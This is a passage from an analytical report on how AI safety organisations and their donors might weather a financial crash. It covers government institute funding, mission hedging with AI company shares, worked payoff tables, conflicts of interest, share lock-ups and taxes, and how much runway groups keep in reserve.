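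Companies are less likely to cut safety work that also improves their products or that the law requires. Laws in the European Union and California require the largest developers to publish or document how they manage severe risks. A company under financial pressure would probably keep the tests it needs for its next release and postpone research that might become useful in five years. Philanthropy pays for much of the long-term work outside companies, so long-term research could lose both of its main sources of funding.

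### Government institutes

Government money for AI safety was growing in late 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute. That is about $161 million, or 29% of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, though the Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

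The British government presented the money as protection against cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers. That framing may make the institute's budget easier to defend in a recession than ordinary research funding, especially if war seems likely, but it may also push the institute towards threats that ministers understand and away from more speculative research on controlling AI. The same package includes a biosecurity laboratory that OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If those companies ran into financial trouble, the government laboratory could lose some of its resources.

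After 2008, government research budgets held up at first and fell later. In 2009 the American stimulus package gave the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, an extra $10 billion. In 2013 automatic cuts to reduce the deficit lowered its budget by about 5%. Britain froze its main science budget at £4.6 billion a year from 2010, and inflation reduced its value by roughly a tenth over four years, though other departments fared worse. If governments followed the same pattern after another crash, their AI safety institutes could support the field while donors were poorest, then face cuts as share prices recovered.

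A change of government can damage government safety research more than a recession. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, but after Donald Trump returned to office its director left and the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reflecting a shift towards national security and competitiveness. This happened even though no depression had reduced the government's ability to pay for safety research. A safety group that relied on government contracts instead of a technology billionaire would be exposed to elections rather than share prices.

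### Salaries and data centres

Safety groups rarely borrow, which gives them an advantage over AI companies in a credit crisis. A data centre developer must keep paying interest when its income falls, but a safety group with no debts can survive by cutting its budget. Safety research also costs far less. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $41 billion, or 23 times what the main philanthropic funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

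A safety group has little to cut besides staff. Suppose it has a budget of $5 million, with $4 million for 20 salaries and $1 million for computing, rent and travel. If it loses 30% of its funding, or $1.5 million, and halves its other costs, it still has to save $1 million on salaries, either by laying off five people or by cutting everyone's pay by a quarter. If AI companies were still hiring, a pay cut might drive away the people it most wanted to keep.

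If an AI company went bankrupt, other companies could buy its data centres and keep using them. Those buyers would also be among the employers most likely to want researchers who lost their jobs when a safety group went bankrupt, and could assign them to work on capabilities.

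## Whether donors should sell AI shares and how much organisations should keep in reserve

Donors can prepare for a crash by selling AI shares and buying safer assets, and research groups can prepare by building up savings. But donors who sell may miss a large rise in the shares, and groups that save leave work undone while AI systems become more powerful.

### How mission hedging works

The most fully developed argument for keeping AI shares is mission hedging, which means investing to have the most money when the cause most needs it. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) introduced the term and the first formal model. In the model, a foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking, invests its endowment. An event then changes both the amount of harm and the value of the investments, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. If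 tobacco sales boom, a foundation that owns tobacco shares has more money when there are more smokers to help.

Let *U* be the value to the foundation of one more dollar after the event, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the returns on two assets. Moving a little money from the second asset to the first is worthwhile if

E[*U*] × E[*r*₁ − *r*₂] + cov(*U*, *r*₁ − *r*₂) > 0.

The first term is the difference in average returns, multiplied by the average value of a dollar. The covariance is positive if the first asset tends to beat the second when dollars are most valuable. An asset with a lower average return can therefore be the better choice.

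Roth Tran then splits the covariance into a part that comes from the whole market and a part specific to the company. A charity that trains unemployed people needs money most in a recession, so it should prefer assets that hardly move with the market. AI safety groups may need more money both when AI companies advance quickly, which favours holding AI shares, and in a depression, when other donors have less to give. The second need counts against AI shares, which tend to fall with the market.

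The hedge can do more good even when it earns less. Hauke Hillebrandt, who extended the idea to AI and other causes, described a climate charity with $1 million to invest. Fossil fuel shares earn it $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if warming is severe, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 in both cases. Every $1,000 the charity spends buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the fossil fuel shares earn $15,000 less on average but buy an average of 3,050 years of healthy life instead of 2,750.

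Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charitable donors, pointed out in *A Preliminary Model of Mission-Correlated Investing* that the theory behind it shows only that the right amount of hedging is more than zero.

### A worked example with AI shares

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI share and a safe asset both cost $1 today, and the table shows what each pays in three possible futures. The catastrophe could be a war, a pandemic or an AI disaster, as long as people survive it and can still use the money.

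| Future | Probability | AI share pays | Safe asset pays | Value of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 0.45 | 1.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Slow AI progress | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1 | *v* |

On average the share pays 0.45 × 1.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.92, so it loses 8% of the donor's money. To find how much good each asset does, multiply each payment by the value of a dollar in that future:

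AI share: 0.45 × 1.6 × 3 + 0.45 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.2 × *v* = 2.34 + 0.02*v*

Safe asset: 0.45 × 1 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 × *v* = 1.80 + 0.10*v*

The share does more good than the safe asset if 0.54 is greater than 0.08*v*, that is, if *v* is below 6.75. If a dollar is worth 3 in a catastrophe, as it is when AI progress is fast, the share does 14% more good despite losing money on average.

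The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a dollar is worth only 2 when progress is fast, *v* must be below about 3.4. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.20 and the other two futures have 0.40 each, *v* must be below 3. But the example assumes an unusually low return on AI shares, since few investors would buy a share they expected to lose 8%. If the share paid 1.9 when progress was fast, it would gain about 5% on average and the threshold would rise to 11.8.

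### What other donors own

The example treats the value of a dollar as fixed, but donors usually fund the best projects first, so each extra dollar does less good. A dollar therefore does the most good when the field has little money. If doubling the field's money halves the value of the next dollar, the right choice for one small donor depends on what the other donors own.

If half the field's money is in AI shares and half in the safe asset, the total becomes 1.3 times its original size when progress is fast, 0.7 times when it is slow and 0.6 times in a catastrophe. The value of a dollar becomes 3/1.3, 1/0.7 and *v*/0.6 respectively. The table shows the same calculation for other mixes.

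| Field's money in AI shares | A small donor should prefer the AI share if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 6.75 |
| 25% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 0.3 |
| 100% | Never |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where every other donor holds only AI shares. The safe asset then does more good than AI shares, even if money is useless in a catastrophe, because the field is so short of money when AI progress is slow.

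If *v* is 3, the field as a whole does best with about a third of its money in AI shares. Founders and staff who can't yet sell might already hold more than that, in which case everyone who is free to choose should hold none.

Christiano (2013) argued in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* that even donors whose gifts hardly change the total cannot ignore this problem, because other donors' investments usually fall at the same time as their own. Wiblin made the same point after FTX failed. Christiano still thought that donors should generally own shares, because shares had earned roughly three percentage points a year more than safe bonds. But he warned that the case for concentrating on one industry weakens if many supporters of the same cause do it, which can leave the whole field exposed to a risk that one donor took as a hedge.

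The calculation assumes that grants fall by the same percentage as donors' wealth. If donors cut grants by a smaller percentage, as most foundations did after 2008, money is less scarce after a crash and the thresholds fall more slowly.

### Whether AI shares are a good hedge

A hedge also has to pay out at the right time. Dickens tested this in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, using data that mostly ended before the AI boom. Across 66 industries between 1973 and 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and the return on its shares was only 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 once the movement of the whole market was subtracted. Chip shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15.

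Dickens then compared AI shares with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The diversified portfolio usually did more good, because its higher expected return outweighed the benefit of having money at the right time. Dickens thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not do more mission hedging. The main exception was donors who can't borrow, who probably should do more of it.

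These results are evidence against using AI shares as a hedge, but they don't show which asset would do better in a depression. Dickens estimates that a diversified portfolio with that much borrowing would have lost about 70% in the 2008 crisis and 85% in the Great Depression. A donor who wants to have money available when others have none needs assets that keep their value, and has to accept a lower return in ordinary years.

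### The case for selling and the case for holding

Jack Lewars, a donation adviser, thinks most donors take too much risk with their wealth, by keeping it in one company's shares, and too little with their giving, by choosing only the safest charities. His main reason for advising them to sell is that a crash would hit most of the movement's funders at once. He also argues that a donor who gives once and can't give again the next year may do more harm than one who never gave.

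Lewars supports this with a study by finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder of about 26,000 American shares since 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and 4% of the companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. Anthropic may belong to that 4%, but a donor with all their money in the company is relying on that.

Volatility also reduces long-term growth, because a large loss takes a larger gain to reverse. Suppose a diversified portfolio typically grows by 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 15%. A portfolio of AI shares with the same average annual return but a standard deviation of 30% would typically grow by about 1.6% a year. Over ten years, the diversified portfolio would typically grow by 63% and the AI shares by 17%.

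The case for holding AI shares depends on their having a much higher average return. Benjamin Todd worked out in 2024 what donors might lose by selling. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market's value to 50%, an AI investor would end up with ten times as much as someone who had put the same amount into the whole market, and about twenty times as much as someone who had put it into everything except AI companies.

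Those losses would be smaller for a donor who sold today, because AI companies are already a larger part of the market. If their share of the market rose from 25% to 50%, an investor in the whole market would end up with half as much as an AI investor, and an investor who avoided AI would end up with a third as much. The money might also arrive too late, because if AI progress suddenly accelerates, donors could become enormously rich with only months left to pay for research. Todd replies that money could still do a great deal of good after AI transforms the economy, for other causes as well as AI safety.

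The experience of Anthropic's staff supports both sides. In April 2026 they could sell some of their shares, but so few did that buyers couldn't get as many shares as they wanted. Those who held made a great deal of money when the company listed. Lewars acknowledged that the bet had paid off well, but one good result doesn't show that the bet was wise for a whole field.

Donors can also sell part of a holding. A donor who sells half of $10 million in AI shares will have $15 million instead of $20 million if the shares double, and $6 million instead of $2 million if they fall by 80%. The field would have a quarter less money after the rise but three times as much after the fall, when money is scarcer.

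Donors who are the main supporters of a young group have another reason for caution. Tomasik, who writes about ethics and charity, argues that such a group badly needs enough money to get started but benefits much less from a windfall.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

Some critics think AI safety donors should sell for a different reason, to avoid a conflict of interest. One reader of Todd's piece compared them to climate donors who invest in oil companies. Slowing the AI industry would make a donor with a large stake in an AI company poorer, so they might oppose a pause in AI development or persuade themselves that dangerous AI is further away than it is.

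Another reader suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund, so that the donor couldn't gain personally. The critic replied that the bias would remain, because people who hope to give away a billion dollars also want their shares to rise.

Todd agreed that owning AI shares could bias donors and make them less credible, and was "pretty worried about this". But he thought donors would give up far more by selling AI shares than by selling oil shares, because AI shares might gain so much more. He doubted that the conflict of interest would make the field's money ten times less useful, which is roughly what it would take to justify giving up nine tenths of it. He also pointed out that selling AI shares would not solve every problem in a crash, since other speculative investments would probably fall too.

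The conflict is hard to avoid because a mission hedge pays out when the mission is going badly. If a grantmaker's endowment were entirely in AI shares and one of its grantees helped to pass a law that slowed AI development, the law might be the field's greatest success and still halve the grantmaker's budget. In theory the field would then need less money, but the grantmaker's staff would have to worry about their jobs.

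Buying listed shares in an AI company usually doesn't fund the company, because the buyer pays another investor. In a model Roth Tran cites, avoiding a polluting company made it invest in cleaner technology only if ethical investors accounted for at least 20% of all investment in it. By contrast, AI safety donors who bought into Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 paid the company directly and helped it to grow.

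### Lock-ups, taxes and sale windows

Many donors couldn't sell quickly because of Anthropic's lock-up. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in an offering and private sale that raised nearly $120 billion.

Large donors would also find it hard to sell at the same time without lowering the price. By MarketWatch's count, the number of freely tradable shares will rise from about 1.1 billion in the offering to 2.75 billion by 2 February 2027. The founders' pledge covers 1.35 billion shares, more than the company sold in the offering.

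After a lock-up ends, many companies let staff sell shares only during short windows following each financial results announcement. Staff can sell outside these windows if they set up a sales schedule in advance, but US rules generally make directors and senior executives wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and other employees at least 30. An executive who begins to worry after prices start falling may therefore be unable to sell until the crash is over. Lock-up agreements also usually prevent insiders from buying financial contracts that would protect them against a fall.

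Taxes give donors another reason to delay selling. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing can owe 23.8% of the proceeds in US federal tax, and California charges up to another 13.3%. Selling $10 million of shares might leave $7.6 million after federal tax alone.

A donor-advised fund removes most of this problem for money that the donor has already decided to give away. The donor can put the $10 million of shares into the fund, which can sell them without paying capital gains tax and keep the whole $10 million for charity. The donor can usually also claim a tax deduction. However, the donor permanently gives up ownership, and the organisation that runs the fund has the final say over investments and grants. Many such organisations sell donated shares soon after receiving them, but this protects the money from a crash only if the fund then holds safe assets.

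Because these funds have no annual payout requirement, they can also serve as a reserve for the whole field. A donor could keep part of the fund in short-term government debt and promise to release a quarter of it if AI shares fell by half. The promise would help because donors who have just lost half their wealth may be tempted to delay giving.

### How to calculate runway

A group can't control when its donors sell, but it can decide how much to save. An organisation's runway is

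(money it can use − debts due soon) ÷ (monthly spending − secure monthly income).

The money an organisation can use excludes grants that it must spend on a particular project, pledges that donors have not yet paid, and buildings. For example, a group with $4 million in the bank that spends $250,000 a month appears to have enough for 16 months. But if $1.5 million of that is only for a fellowship programme and the group owes $500,000, it has $2 million it can use, which would last eight months. This calculation assumes no secure income, which is sensible for a group whose donors could all stop giving at the same time.

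Many nonprofits have much less. When the Nonprofit Finance Fund, an American lender, surveyed nonprofits in early 2009, 31% had less than one month's cash and another 31% had less than three months'.

Most studies of financially vulnerable nonprofits cover fields other than AI safety. In 1991 the economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed four signs that a nonprofit is vulnerable: low net assets, few sources of revenue, low administrative costs and small surpluses. Mark Hager tested these signs on arts organisations in 2001 and found that they helped predict closures, although some worked only for certain kinds of group. Mirae Kim and Dyana Mason found that arts and social-service groups that already had reserves when the COVID-19 pandemic began were less likely to lose staff or reduce their hours. Well-managed groups may be both more likely to save and better at handling a crisis,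 so the reserves may not explain the whole difference. Their study also covered only the first few months of the pandemic and did not measure whether the groups survived.

### One budget with 6 and with 24 months of savings

A hypothetical safety group spends $6 million a year, of which one funder provides $3.6 million and several others provide $2.4 million. If the main funder stops giving in a crash and the others cut their grants by a quarter, the group's income falls to $1.8 million a year. That is $4.2 million a year less than it spends, or $350,000 a month.

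| | 6 months of savings | 24 months of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $3 million | $12 million |
| Time until the money runs out, with no cuts | 9 months | 34 months |
| The same, after cutting spending by 30% | 15 months | 60 months |
| Cut needed to last 3.6 years | 56% | 14% |

The last row uses the average time output took to reach its lowest point in past economic disasters. To survive that long, the group would have to dismiss most of its researchers if it had six months of savings, but could keep most of them if it had 24.

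The smaller reserve could still be enough for a crisis like the one in 2022, when Open Philanthropy paused new commitments for only a few months. But the group couldn't safely spend all of it. If it set aside two months' spending to pay staff and settle contracts in case it had to close, the rest would last less than six months instead of nine.

Savings protect a group only if they keep their value. If the group held its $12 million in AI shares and they halved, the money would last 17 months instead of 34. Cash has risks too. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, US deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor, and many technology companies spent a weekend unable to reach their money before the government guaranteed all deposits. A group can reduce these risks by using more than one bank and buying short-term government debt, some of it linked to inflation.

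### Prepaid grants and limits on one funder's share

Donors can lengthen a group's runway by paying multi-year grants in advance. Suppose a donor promises $2 million a year for three years and loses everything after the first annual payment. The group loses the remaining $4 million, but it would still have that money if the donor had paid all $6 million at the start, though a bankruptcy estate might try to recover the grant.

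Prepayment moves the risk from the group to the donor, who gives up two years of investment returns on the later payments and can't withhold them if the work goes badly. The donor could instead put the remaining $4 million into a donor-advised fund and recommend one payment a year. The money would no longer depend on the donor's fortune, and the donor could still recommend stopping the grant.

Organisations can also protect themselves by limiting how much of their money comes from one funder, as many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to do. Coefficient has sometimes helped by offering to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. New donors can also make a group more persuasive, for example when a conservative policy group has conservative donors.

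The limits help less in a general crash. If the main funder in the hypothetical budget had provided 40% of the money instead of 60%, other donors would have provided $3.6 million before the crash and $2.7 million after it. The $3 million of savings would then last 11 months instead of nine. Finding those extra donors would be worthwhile, but it would protect the organisation only about as much as saving another $800,000.

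### Emergency funds

After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy's call for applications served as an improvised emergency fund. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, also offered grants of under $10,000 to people who had been counting on FTX money. For someone who can't pay next month's rent, how quickly a grant arrives matters more than its size. Nonlinear modelled its offer on Fast Grants, which funded COVID-19 research in 2020 and aimed to answer scientists within 48 hours.

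A shared fund can be much cheaper than separate savings if groups get into trouble at different times. Suppose ten groups each spend $2 million a year and want an extra year's spending in reserve. Saving separately, they would need $20 million in total. If no more than three ever lost their funding at once, a shared fund of $6 million would be enough. But in a depression all ten might need help, and $6 million would cover their full costs for less than four months. An emergency fund for AI safety would therefore need far more money to prepare for a crash than for another collapse like FTX's, and it would have to keep that money outside AI shares.

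The fund's managers would also need rules for choosing whom to help. Otherwise, they would have to judge dozens of groups in a few weeks, when their own donors were least able to add money.

### The cost of idle money

In the hypothetical budget, keeping 24 months of spending in reserve instead of 6 would take another $9 million, enough to fund 45 researchers for a year at $200,000 each. If every organisation supported by the $1.78 billion expected in 2026 saved an extra 18 months of spending, the field would have to set aside about $2.7 billion.

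Delaying spending matters more if dangerous AI systems are near. Coefficient argued in 2025 that philanthropy had only a "narrow window" to make an unusually large difference. Money that a group still holds in reserve when that window closes may do little good.

A simple calculation shows how to weigh the two risks. Let a dollar spent now be worth 1. A dollar saved is worth *k* if a crash comes, because it keeps an experienced team together, and *d* if no crash comes and the group spends it later. If *p* is the probability of a crash, saving is better when

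*pk* + (1 − *p*)*d* > 1.

Suppose *k* is 2.5. If powerful AI is far away and *d* is 0.7, saving is worthwhile when the probability of a crash is above 17%. If powerful AI is near and *d* is 0.3, the probability must be above 32%.

The first few months of savings probably have the highest *k*, because they give a group time to look for another funder and avoid a sudden closure. A twentieth month of savings helps only in a long slump. A group that expects dangerous systems within two years therefore has good reason to keep six months' savings but less reason to keep 24. The larger reserve makes more sense for a group that expects them in ten years.
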